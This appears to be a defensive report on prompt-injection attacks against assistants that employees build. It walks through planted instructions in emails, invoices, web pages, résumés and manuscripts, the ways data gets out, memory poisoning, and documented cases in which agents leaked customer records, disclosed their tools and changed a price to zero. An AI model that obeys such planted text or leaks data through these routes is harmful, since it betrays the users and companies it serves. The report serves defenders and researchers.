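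*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with fine print. Six AI agents that operate web pages attempted tasks such as booking flights or renting cars on altered copies of real websites. In one type of attack, a privacy policy popped up before the task was finished, containing planted instructions and wording that made the collection of irrelevant personal data sound legitimate. The attack succeeded 66 to 74 percent of the time against agents based on GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek, all models from 2025 or earlier.

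The researchers also had 39 people do the tasks themselves, and 97.4 percent consented to the malicious policies. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, so the result is weak evidence of how people read a one-page invoice. It is more relevant to long contracts, terms of delivery and the small print under emails. People skip such text because they have learned that it rarely matters, but a model processes all of it.

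### Do people notice when an assistant has been manipulated?

The most direct evidence comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 303 people online and gave each three of nine tasks to do with an AI assistant. Most participants had a university degree, and about half used language models every day. The researchers had rigged every task. In one, a hidden note in a CV changed the assistant's ranking of job applicants. In another, a malicious email made the assistant send out private information and delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything in the assistant's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

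Among participants who had seen only a general notice about risks at the start, 8.6 percent answered "yes" or "unsure," and 2.7 percent could describe what had gone wrong. In the email task, 9.3 percent noticed something. An alert that interrupted the work raised the overall share who noticed something to 25 percent, but most people still missed the attack.

About three quarters of the participants said beforehand that they could recognize problems with AI, but they noticed no more than the others. IT professionals did slightly worse than other participants, at 6.8 against 9.6 percent with the general notice. This gap is small, though Li and colleagues emphasize it as an "expert's paradox." Participants' comments suggest that they were concentrating on the task and checking only part of the output. One explained, "I only checked the first few things if they matched."

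The paper gives two different sets of sizes for the groups that saw different warnings (101, 103 and 99 people in one place, and 183, 60 and 60 in another), which makes the comparison between warnings less reliable. Every task contained an attack, so there is no way to tell how many participants would have called an honest assistant's output questionable. Some of the 8.6 percent may have felt only a general unease, which would make the true share even lower.

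However, the participants were doing invented tasks for pay. An accounts clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years might notice a wrong address that a stranger would accept, but we don't know how much difference such familiarity makes.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which studied manipulative behaviour by assistants without any attacker, hints at what people notice. Participants were often alarmed when the assistant suddenly asked personal questions, and many became suspicious when it flattered them too much. They tended to overlook subtle persuasion as long as the reply contained the information they needed. A planted instruction that changes one record and leaves the rest of the summary correct gives users none of the signals those participants reacted to.

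In all of these experiments, people were present while the assistant worked. None tested colleagues who read an automation's output the next morning, or builders who have to recognize an attack in a run's history. The evidence that people miss attacks in unattended automations is therefore indirect, although these colleagues and builders have less information than the participants had.

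## Which choices made while building decide how much damage is possible?

People who rely on an assistant often miss an attack, so the harm depends largely on what the assistant can do. The builder decides this when she sets up its trigger, sources, access rights, tools and outputs, and again when she shares it with colleagues. In most of these decisions, the option that takes her less work also gives an attacker more to use.

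### Who can start it

New agents in Copilot Studio require a Microsoft sign-in by default, according to Microsoft. A builder can switch to "No authentication," which lets anyone with the link message the agent. Microsoft (2026) lists this among ten misconfigurations it finds in companies' agents. Some builders turn the sign-in off for a test and forget to turn it back on, and others think it is optional. Copilot Studio warns builders when they choose the setting and again when they publish.

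A sign-in does not protect an automation that starts when an outside email arrives, such as the one for the supplier inbox. This design is standard. In Microsoft's beginner course *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, students build an agent that starts when a message reaches a monitored Outlook inbox.

The trigger then sends the agent a message called the payload, which can combine details of the event with the builder's instructions for handling it. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* recommends putting instructions in the payload for agents with several triggers, because this keeps the general instructions short. But it also puts a stranger's text in the same message as the builder's instructions. Microsoft warns that conflicts between the payload and the general instructions can cause unexpected results. The warning is about contradictions between the builder's own instructions,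 but an attacker can create such a conflict on purpose.

In Slack, a ChatGPT workspace agent can respond to every message in a channel or only to messages that mention it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. If it responds to every message, colleagues don't have to mention it, but a customer's email pasted into the channel also starts a run, even if the colleague who pasted it only wanted to show it to the team.

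### What it reads

Each connected source that outsiders can write to gives an attacker another place to plant an instruction, and each confidential source gives the attacker something to steal. A mailbox does both, because outsiders can send email to it and it holds confidential messages. Connecting a whole mailbox or shared folder and turning on web search is easiest for the builder, who then never has to add a missing source.

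OpenAI lets builders restrict what an agent can request through a connection, for example to a single Google document, but these constraints don't filter the results. If a builder forbids searches for the word "confidential," a search for something else can still return an email containing that word.

### Whose access rights it uses

Each connector signs in to a service with somebody's account. It can use the account of the person talking to the assistant, so each user gets only what they could open themselves. It can also use *maker credentials*, which give the assistant its builder's access rights, whoever is using it. Maker credentials are convenient because colleagues don't have to sign in or have their own accounts.

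Suppose the woman who built the supplier-inbox assistant can open a folder of supplier contracts, but the department's intern cannot. She connects the folder through her own account and shares the assistant with the department so that people stop asking her about payment terms. The intern asks the assistant what discount Hartwell Paper gives the company. The assistant opens the contract using the builder's access and gives him the answer. This happens without an attack or any change to the folder's permissions.

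If an assistant's connector signs in with an account that can open the contracts folder, an intern can use the assistant to search that folder even if his own account can't open it. If the connector used the intern's account instead, he would be denied access. A stranger with no account can exploit the same access by planting an instruction in an invoice that tells the assistant to search the folder, which makes the assistant a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its access for someone who lacks it.

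Builders often share their own access for innocent reasons. Duffy (2026), writing on Microsoft's support forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for IT requests, through his own read-only access. The official answer he received didn't work, but a coworker pointed him to the option for maker-provided credentials, which solved his problem.

Sources differ on whose account a Copilot Studio tool uses by default. Microsoft states that tools use the user's own account unless the builder changes this, in which case she sees a warning. But its list of misconfigurations says the builder's account is the default for "certain tools," without naming them. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that a tool's connection uses the creator's credentials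 by default. Microsoft and Maxwell-Stewart may be describing different tools or versions, so a builder has to check the setting for each tool. Microsoft allows both settings across an organization until an administrator forbids one.

The disagreement hardly matters for automations. According to *Event trigger overview*, event triggers can use only the builder's account, and unattended actions that need a sign-in must use it too because nobody is present to sign in. An administrator who forbids the use of the builder's account ("maker credentials") therefore stops these agents from working. In a notice that Ferreira reposted in *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, Microsoft announced triggers that use the account of whoever switches the agent on. An agent with such a trigger would still act on a stranger's email with an employee's rights.

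Other platforms have similar constraints:

- **n8n.** One fixed account for everyone who runs a workflow is the default, according to n8n's *End-user credentials*. Separate accounts for each user are a preview feature for customers on the Enterprise plan, and they do not work with email triggers.
- **ChatGPT workspace agents.** The builder chooses for each app between the user's account and a shared one. In Slack the agent generally relies on a shared one, because Slack cannot pause a run while each user signs in, as OpenAI explains in its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). OpenAI advises builders to use a separate service account for this and not their personal one.

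### Which tools it has, and what chooses the steps

An attacker can use a planted instruction to request any action the assistant has, so leaving all of a connector's actions switched on exposes some that the assistant's normal work never needs. It does save the builder from having to come back and switch on more actions when the job grows.

The settings of each action also affect how much damage is possible. An email tool with a fixed recipient can send only to that address. If the model fills in the recipient during the run, a planted instruction can supply the attacker's address. Microsoft lists this setup as one of ten misconfigurations. In ChatGPT workspace agents, actions that send, edit or delete something require approval by default, but for some apps the builder can choose "Never ask," which is tempting for an agent that runs at night.

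The builder also decides, sometimes without noticing, whether the model chooses the steps. In a *fixed workflow*, she sets the steps in advance and the model does one of them. In a fixed version of the supplier inbox, the model would read each email and return the supplier, the amount and the due date. Ordinary software would then look up the supplier and post the three values to the team chat. A planted instruction could still make the model return a false amount, but it could not make the workflow change a supplier's record, because no step does that and the model's output cannot add one.

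An *agent* receives a goal and a set of tools, and the model decides what to do after each result. This is useful for tasks that don't follow a fixed pattern, such as handling an invoice that refers to an earlier email. But a planted instruction can also make the agent combine tools in an order the builder never considered, such as searching the contracts and then sending a reply.

Copilot Studio offers event triggers only for agents of this second kind. Microsoft points out that the agent cannot invent new actions, so the builder's list of tools still limits what it can do.

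One experiment suggests that attacks succeed less often when agents have less freedom to choose their steps. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 harmless requests, adding five different attacks to each request. The attacks succeeded 90.55 percent of the time on average when agents decided one step at a time, and 79.05 percent when they first wrote a plan. Planning helped every model except DeepSeek-V3. The plan only guided these agents, whereas a fixed workflow leaves the model no choice of steps, so fixing the steps would probably reduce attacks more than planning did. The attacks were also carefully crafted, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday risk.

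### Where the output goes

The supplier-inbox assistant posts its summary to a team chat, where a planted instruction can at most mislead colleagues. Letting it reply to suppliers directly would save the team some typing but also give an attacker a way to receive data. The replica of McKinsey's customer-service agent that Sharbat attacked had such a reply tool.

Writing results to a shared table carries risks even though everything stays inside the company. Microsoft warns that an agent that fills a table from incoming emails can copy sensitive content to a place where other people can read it. The agent can also copy a planted instruction into the table, and the next assistant that reads the table will find that instruction in a company record.

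### With whom it is shared

A new Copilot Studio agent isn't shared with anyone. In Copilot Studio lite, the simpler version for office staff, any user can share an agent with the whole organization unless an administrator restricts this, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*.

Sharing an agent that uses maker credentials also shares the builder's access. Microsoft plans to detect such agents and prevent builders from sharing them, but its July roadmap entry, *RM566873* (2026), lists the feature as still in development.

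Sharing can also reveal how an assistant works. Anyone allowed to chat with a ChatGPT workspace agent can view its instructions and tools. A dishonest colleague, or a criminal who has taken over a colleague's account, could read this information directly, whereas Sharbat had to extract much of it from his target by email.

According to n8n, anyone who can edit a shared workflow can use every account connected to it, including accounts that nobody shared with them separately. In the forum thread *Security risk using credentials from other users in the same n8n instance?*, the user konradsl reports accidentally using a colleague's Outlook account because n8n had preselected it. A reply said this is by design, because a workflow has to run with the accounts its builder set up.

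Access can also last longer than anyone intended. Microsoft's list includes agents that go on running after their owners have left the company.

### The lethal trifecta

The most serious cases come from combinations of these choices. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the assistant to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

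The supplier-inbox assistant has access to private data in its mailbox, spreadsheet and supplier records. It reads untrusted content whenever an email arrives. If the builder lets it reply to suppliers, it also has an obvious way to send private data outside the company.

Forbidding replies does not remove the third element, because the assistant also fetches suppliers' websites. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can pass on stolen information. If the model chooses the address, it can put confidential text in that address, and whoever runs the website can read the text in the server's records.

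Willison's rule addresses data theft, so an assistant that follows it can still do other kinds of damage. The table applies the rule to five possible harms in the supplier-inbox example.

| Harm | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger receives a supplier's contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| The assistant replaces a supplier's bank details | No | Yes | No | Permission to edit records |
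| The summary gives a false amount | No | Yes | No | A colleague who relies on it |
| The company's address sends out a fraudulent email | No | Yes | Yes | A recipient the model can choose |
| The intern reads a contract | Yes | No | No | Maker credentials and sharing |

Changing the bank details could cost the most money, and it requires only one of Willison's three elements. A builder who relies only on Willison's rule would approve an assistant that reads strangers' invoices and edits payment records, as long as it cannot send anything out.

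### Tenable's travel assistant

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, shows how ordinary permissions can do damage when the only restriction on them is a written one. For a test, the researchers built an AI travel agent in Copilot Studio that customers could use without any employee taking part. It stored bookings in a SharePoint file filled with invented names and card numbers. It had separate tools to create a booking, look one up by its number, and change one. It used a price list for extras, such as a spa day, as a knowledge source.

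The researchers gave the agent restrictive instructions, and Tenable says the agent violated its core instruction when it disclosed other customers' records. At first the agent refused to reveal its tools. After the researchers rephrased the request, it listed them all with descriptions.

They then asked for three bookings by number, and the agent returned the card details for each in a single answer. They had chosen a tool that fetches one record at a time, expecting this to limit each customer to one booking, but the agent ran it three times. Tenable says a plain request was enough. Nothing in the set-up it describes checked whether a booking belonged to the person asking, so the written rule was the only protection.

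Finally, the researchers had the agent change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The builder had given the agent the editing tool so that customers could change their dates or number of guests, but the same permission covered the price field.

In this test, Tenable used direct injection on an agent it had built itself. Tenable also sells products that protect such agents. It does not report how often its requests failed. Its researchers could read each answer and try again, which someone who plants an instruction in an email usually cannot do.

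The price change would be the easiest to reproduce with an indirect attack. If the agent also read incoming mail, an instruction planted in an email could make it call the same editing tool, and the new price would remain in the record whether or not the attacker saw a reply. An indirect attack would reproduce only part of the card theft, because in Tenable's test the card details appeared in the attacker's own chat. An attacker who only sends an email would also need a way to retrieve them.

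### Are employee-built assistants riskier than professional ones?

Many security companies assume so, and there are reasons to think they are right. In one Microsoft example, someone on a support team connects a help-desk agent to a company database and turns off the sign-in because the agent is "only" for internal use. That agent has more than half of the ten misconfigurations on the list, and Microsoft says security staff rarely get an alert when someone creates one like it. Maxwell-Stewart adds that the controls that would limit the damage are all off unless someone turns them on. Microsoft and BeyondTrust both sell security products, but their explanation is plausible, because an accounts clerk has no particular reason to know what a connector's permissions allow, and often nobody reviews her work.

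Willison offers another reason. When researchers report a way to leak data from a vendor's product, the vendor usually blocks it quickly, but if an employee combines tools from several companies, no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

Professional development has not prevented the problem, though. Willison lists 17 cases of data theft through products from experienced vendors between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a later case from the security company PromptArmor. Instructions on a web page, in type one pixel high, made Google's programming tool Antigravity collect credentials and code and send them out. The list is not evidence that vendors' products are worse, because researchers examine famous products far more often than an invoice sorter built by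 a clerk.

Employees also start with some protections that a programmer working directly with a model would have to add. Copilot Studio, for example, turns on sign-in, warnings and a filter for injection attempts by default.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing employee-built assistants with professionally built ones. The study tested jailbreaking prompts on 14,904 custom GPTs from OpenAI's public store and on eight of OpenAI's own models. More than 95 percent of the custom GPTs lacked adequate protection, and the models without customization were generally more secure. But the prompts came from the user, and the study did not test planted instructions. The comparison is also imperfect because anyone can publish in the store, so some of the custom GPTs may be the work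 of professional developers, and a model without customization is not a professionally built assistant with access to company data.

Surveys do not answer the question either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53 percent of organizations, based on a survey of 445 IT and security professionals. Zenity, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The published results do not separate agents by who built them.

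The claim that employees build riskier assistants than professional developers is only a reasonable guess without a fair test. Such a test would give both groups the same task and company data, then send their assistants the same planted instructions. The settings an assistant runs with are better evidence of what an attacker could do with it than its builder's job title.

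## How can planted instructions change what the assistant says?

An assistant that can only read and answer can still do harm, because a user may act on a false answer. Even if the supplier-inbox assistant can't reply to suppliers or edit records, a planted instruction can make it give a clerk the wrong bank account. The clerk then makes the transfer using her own access to the payment system. The attack depends on her believing the answer, so a check before she pays can stop it.

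Attackers can make an assistant state something false, show the user a link or a warning, favour one option over others, or keep something from the user.

### False facts

In August 2025, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity showed Google's Gemini giving a user an attacker's bank details. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's write-up of the talk, the attacker sends the victim an email or calendar invitation containing an instruction tied to a question the victim is likely to ask. When the victim later asks Gemini for a vendor's routing details, Gemini gives the attacker's instead. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* describes the bank account as a customer's, but Zenity's version makes more sense as a fraud because companies pay their vendors.

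The victim in this demonstration asks a sensible question about their own email and gets the kind of answer they would expect. Zenity classifies the attack as "1click" because it succeeds only if the user then does something unwise, such as making the transfer.

This was a test, and neither account gives a success rate. Zenity said Google had declined to fix the problem. Google told SecurityWeek that it had recently added several layers of defence that fix this type of issue, and that attackers rarely used the technique. The demonstration is good evidence of what was possible in mid-2025, but not of how Gemini behaves now.

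### Links and warnings in the assistant's voice

A planted instruction can also put a phishing message in the assistant's answer. The security company Permiso tested this in *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026. Its researchers added an instruction to a page about a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarize it. ChatGPT summarized the project correctly, then added a notice about a new device on the user's account, with a clickable link to the researchers' website. Nothing showed that the link came from the page.

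The notice follows an accurate summary that the user requested, and it appears in the interface of the company that runs the account. An email filter cannot stop it because no email is involved.

In another version, ChatGPT displayed a QR code from the researchers' server. Someone who scans the code opens the link on a phone, where the desktop browser's link previews and lists of blocked sites don't apply. The attack also worked on an ordinary web page that the researchers hosted. Permiso blames ChatGPT for displaying links and images from an outside page as part of its own answer. It doesn't blame Firefox, which only passes on the page's text.

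Permiso had demonstrated a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot's email summaries earlier, in March, according to The Hacker News (2026). An employee can therefore encounter such a message when summarizing a web page or her inbox.

OpenAI could not reproduce the problem from Permiso's first report, sent on 29 April. It marked a more detailed version as not applicable, then as a duplicate of someone else's report. Permiso, which sells security software, shows successful attempts without saying how many failed. It also didn't test whether people would click the link or scan the code.

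### Biased rankings

Employees often ask assistants to compare job applicants, bids or products, and the applicants, bidders and sellers all have a reason to influence the result. The best evidence comes from résumés and scientific manuscripts.

#### Résumés

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1 percent, for hidden text meant to influence automated screening.

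Over 90 percent of the flagged résumés contained hidden data but no command, so they were not prompt injection. The applicants had hidden lists of skills, made-up experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some of this text dates from 2019, before screening with language models was common, and was probably aimed at keyword searches. The paper's percentages imply that only about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained commands.

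Zhang and colleagues call their 1 percent figure a lower bound because the detector can miss hidden text. But they also estimate that about 14 percent of its detections are false alarms, which would by themselves make the true figure lower than 1 percent. They did not examine whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview or a job.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how much a command could help a job applicant. Two models ranked ten invented applicants for an IT support job. One résumé contained an added sentence that either praised the applicant or ordered the model to rate them above everyone else.

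When all ten applicants were equally experienced, the planted order moved its applicant up by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 places with GPT-4o-mini. Praise worked just as well on DeepSeek-V3.2 but gained only 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage shrank as more applicants used the same trick, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it had almost disappeared when eight of the ten did so.

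The researchers also tested a group in which half the applicants had ten years of experience and half had five. They conclude that a less experienced applicant can "occasionally" outrank a more experienced one. That word seems too mild for DeepSeek-V3.2, where the planted instruction moved less experienced applicants up by 6.5 places on average. A gain of that size would move even a last-place applicant to between third and fourth, ahead of at least half of the more experienced group. With GPT-4o-mini, the average gain was 2.6 places.

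The experiment covered one job and short lists of nearly identical résumés, and it did not go beyond the ranking. A recruiter who interviews the top five might still reject the applicant who planted the instructions, but an applicant pushed down to sixth place as a result would not get an interview.

#### Scientific manuscripts

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their manuscripts to get favourable reviews from peer reviewers who use a language model. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv in July 2025. One author planned to withdraw the manuscript, and another defended the practice as a test for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a test could have used a neutral instruction, and these all asked for praise.

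Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to a 2024 machine learning conference. A short planted request for high scores raised GPT-5-mini's share of positive ratings from 54 to 100 percent. The request had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose share was already 94 percent and rose to 100. Human reviewers had given the same papers positive ratings 43 percent of the time.

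A planted request for low scores reduced the share of positive ratings to zero for both models. Some models' scores hardly changed with either request, but most of these models also gave many scores that the review form did not allow. The attack may have failed on them only because they were poor at following instructions in general.

Neither study shows that a hidden instruction got a paper accepted. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provides better evidence that planted text can influence the reviews people submit. According to The Transmitter (2026), its organizers put hidden instructions in every paper submitted for the 2026 conference and identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI against the rules. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference penalized 398 reviewers who had agreed to the rules by rejecting their 497 papers,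 about 2 percent of all submissions.

For the method to work, the hidden instructions must have left recognizable traces in the reviews. The reviewers, who were experts in machine learning, were responsible for the text but submitted it without noticing or removing the traces. The organizers wanted to detect AI use, not raise scores, so the episode doesn't show how often an author could get a better rating this way.

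### Omissions

A planted instruction can make a summary misleading by having the assistant leave something out, even if every sentence in the summary is accurate. For example, a supplier might send a contract that renews automatically for three years unless the customer cancels by a certain date, and hide an instruction in the file telling the assistant to cover only price and delivery. The buyer would get a correct summary of both and could sign without knowing about the renewal. An omission like this is harder to catch than a false account number, which the buyer could compare with the true one, because nothing in the summary refers to the missing clause.

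This contract is an invented example. The closest documented attempts in real use are in Lin's 18 manuscripts from July 2025. Four contained instructions for the model not to mention weaknesses, and three others listed trivial weaknesses for it to mention instead.

Tests of such instructions have had mixed results. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a trial, repeated five times, of one such instruction on GPT-4o. The model still pointed out weaknesses, and its rating was already very high without the instruction. A longer instruction in *Are We There Yet?* (2024) specified which strengths the model should emphasize and which weaknesses it should play down. According to Lin, this instruction raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

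The evidence for email also comes from a test, the competition scenario in which an assistant left a contract deadline out of its summary.

The wording of the user's request may affect whether hidden instructions work. When Lin explicitly asked for critical comments, the hidden instructions did not change the output. A buyer could similarly ask for every clause that is unfavourable to her company, which leaves the assistant less freedom to skip one than a request for a summary does. But Lin's test was informal, and an attacker could write instructions with such requests in mind, so the buyer still has to read any important contract herself.

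### How a false statement can outlast the conversation

Many assistants have a *memory*, a store of facts and preferences that the platform can add to the context of later conversations. If a planted instruction gets a false statement into memory, the assistant can repeat that statement weeks later, when the email or web page that contained the instruction is no longer in the context.

In the same 2025 talk, Zenity showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT recommend malicious software when the user asked for help with code. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists the attack as fixed, meaning that the planted text Zenity had used no longer worked.

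In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a slower version in a hypothetical scenario based on cases researchers had reported to it. A user opens a shared document with hidden instructions, and the assistant processes it without doing anything unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's text to memory. By then, the user has little reason to suspect the document.

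Microsoft says its Copilot checks text for planted instructions before saving it to memory and compares explicit requests to save a memory with what the user asked for. It also logs changes to memory so that security staff can investigate them. Users can view and delete their saved memories in the settings, but they would need to suspect a problem or look regularly to notice a planted one.

A shared knowledge source can have the same effect without any memory feature. If the supplier-inbox assistant, or a colleague who trusts its summary, copies a false account number into the department's supplier spreadsheet, every assistant that uses the spreadsheet can give that number to anyone who asks. Deleting the attacker's email doesn't remove the number from the spreadsheet. The false entry is also harder to filter out than the original instruction because it is only a number and contains no command.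 But colleagues can open the spreadsheet and correct it, whereas they usually can't see what an assistant has stored about someone else.

### Recommendation poisoning

Ordinary businesses have already tried to influence assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened an assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary of the page and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future. Some prompts told the assistant to store whole paragraphs of advertising.

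Unlike an instruction planted in a document, a prompt in a link's address reaches the assistant as the user's own request, so training a model to distrust text in documents and web pages does not help. The user has authorized a summary but has probably not read the rest of the prompt.

Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making buttons with such prompts were advertised as a way to increase a company's presence in AI answers.

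Some later accounts confuse the number of companies with the number of prompts. A summary marked as AI-generated in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as "over 50," which is Microsoft's rounded number of prompts.

The study covers only links that appeared in emails, so it would miss a button that was only on a website. It also doesn't report how many links the researchers examined or how many people clicked, so it gives no rate. Most importantly, it counts attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot. Microsoft's story of a finance director who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is invented. The study is strong evidence that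 companies are trying to influence assistants this way, but it doesn't show that anyone bought a product as a result.

### The supplier summary with a false account number

Suppose the accounts team has asked the supplier-inbox assistant to include the supplier's bank account in its summaries, so that nobody has to open an invoice to pay it. Hartwell Paper sends a genuine invoice for $1,840.00, payable to an account ending in 2096. The assistant then visits Hartwell's website to check the address. An attacker has broken into the website and planted an instruction to report a different account.

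The team receives this summary:

> Hartwell Paper, invoice 4417, $1,840.00, due 30 November. Pay to account ending 7731. Supplier found in the list.

The format is the usual one, and only the account number is wrong. The table shows which checks would catch the change before the company pays.

| Check | Would it catch the false account? |
|---|---|
| Software confirms that every field is filled in and has the right format | No. The attacker's account number is a valid one. |
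| A clerk compares the total with the purchase order | No. The total is correct. |
| A clerk confirms who sent the invoice | No. Hartwell Paper really did send it. |
| A manager approves the payment after reading the summary | No. The manager sees the same false number. |
| A clerk asks the assistant to check its answer | Not reliably. The assistant may still have the planted instruction in its context, or may visit the website again. |
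| A clerk compares the account number with the one on the invoice | Yes, because this invoice is genuine. On a forged invoice, the numbers could match. |
| Ordinary software compares the account number with the supplier's record | Yes, unless someone has already changed the record. |
| A clerk phones Hartwell Paper on a number the company already had | Yes. A phone number taken from the summary or the website could be the attacker's. |

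Comparing the account number with the supplier's record is the easiest of the successful checks to repeat for every invoice, because it doesn't rely on a busy clerk remembering it. The comparison must run outside the language model and use the account number the company is about to pay. If the assistant makes the comparison, the planted instruction can also make the assistant falsely report that the numbers match.

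## How does confidential information get out?

The assistant or the software around it can often send confidential data directly to the attacker, without an employee doing anything. A false account number, by contrast, does no harm until a clerk acts on it. Afterwards, the company cannot get a leaked contract back, though it can correct a false record.

### The four steps of a leak

Suppose the builder of the supplier-inbox assistant has connected the contracts folder and allowed replies to suppliers. A leak would then take four steps:

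1. **The planted text arrives.** The attacker emails an invoice that contains a planted instruction.
2. **The assistant reads it.** The email starts a run, and the platform adds the text of the invoice to the context.
3. **The assistant gathers data.** The model makes a tool call to search the contracts folder, which it can open with the builder's access rights.
4. **The data leaves.** With another tool call, the model emails a contract to the attacker.

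Blocking any one of these steps prevents the leak. The first is hard to block because companies want strangers to write to them. Whether the second happens depends on the tool's design. An automation with an email trigger reads every message, but a chat assistant reads an email only if its search retrieves it as relevant to someone's question. To reach a chat assistant, the attacker has to guess what employees will ask or send a message that touches on many subjects.

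In the third step, the assistant acts as a confused deputy, so how much it can gather depends on what its account can open, which is often more than anyone intended. Microsoft says its Copilot reaches only data the user already has permission to view, but old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups can make that a lot, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, says in the article that companies' permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired." An assistant's first search might turn up a salary list that had gone unnoticed in a shared folder for years. Bargury is talking about employees who stumble on secrets, but an attacker who can direct the assistant benefits in the same way.

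### The ways out

The simplest method is email, since the assistant writes the data into a message and sends it. Most other methods use a URL on the attacker's website with the confidential text added to it. The attacker receives the text as soon as any program requests the URL, even if there is no page or image to return.

A link with such an address leaks information only if someone clicks it, but the browser fetches an image automatically to display the assistant's answer.

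| Exit | Where the data is | What sends it to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reply email | In the message | The assistant's email tool |
| Link in the answer | In the link's address | The user's browser, after a click |
| Image in the answer | In the image's address | The user's browser, automatically |
| Generated file | In an address inside the file | Software that processes the saved file in the background |
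| Web-retrieval tool | In the address the model asks to open | The tool |
| Code | In a program the model writes | The computer that runs the program |

A builder adds an email tool on purpose, but the platform may supply several of the other exits without her having asked for them.

### Zenity's customer-service agent

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* gives the fullest account of a leak from the kind of assistant an employee could build. The assistant was Zenity's replica of McKinsey's customer-service agent. Zenity's researchers first emailed the replica and received the name of its knowledge source and a list of its tools, then used both to make it leak information.

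The agent accepted email from any sender, so a single message was enough for the first two steps. The researchers then emailed it again, asking for the contents of "Customer Support Account Owners.csv," the file it had named earlier. Seconds later, the agent emailed the whole file to their outside address. The file had only about ten rows because the replica was small, but Zenity says an agent like this can send about 100 rows at a time.

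The researchers then targeted the customer records, which the agent could look up in Salesforce to fill in missing details before forwarding a customer's request to the right employee. They emailed the agent instructions on how to use this lookup tool and where to send the results. It replied with dozens of complete records, as many as would fit in one message. Zenity describes this as the company's "entire CRM," meaning its whole customer database. That overstates what a single email returned, although an attacker could presumably have asked for more.

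The lookup tool fetched records and the email tool sent a message, as the builder had set them up to do. Neither step required breaking into Salesforce or the mail system, and no employee had to open, click or approve anything.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft acknowledged the report on 28 February, confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. Zenity confirmed the next day that its attack no longer worked. On 28 April Microsoft paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty and rated the problem critical.

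Microsoft did not explain the fix. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a filter that recognizes planted instructions and stops them before they reach the agent. Like David C, Zenity objects that an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. It compares the fix to adding one sample of malicious software to a list of blocked files.

*AgentFlayer* does not show a new attack getting past the fix. But another company reported a leak from Copilot Studio seven months after the fix, which supports Zenity's argument.

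Zenity advises builders to name the exact addresses that can start an agent. This would have stopped Zenity's own attack, but a customer-service inbox that accepts only known senders is useless to new customers. The company could apply the rule more easily to the supplier inbox because it has a list of its suppliers, but a criminal who had taken over a supplier's mailbox would still get through.

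### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes two attacks that start with a web form, which the security company Capsule Security published in April 2026. ShareLeak used a SharePoint form whose entries went to a Copilot Studio agent. PipeLeak targeted Salesforce's Agentforce through a public lead form, where potential customers leave their details for the sales team.

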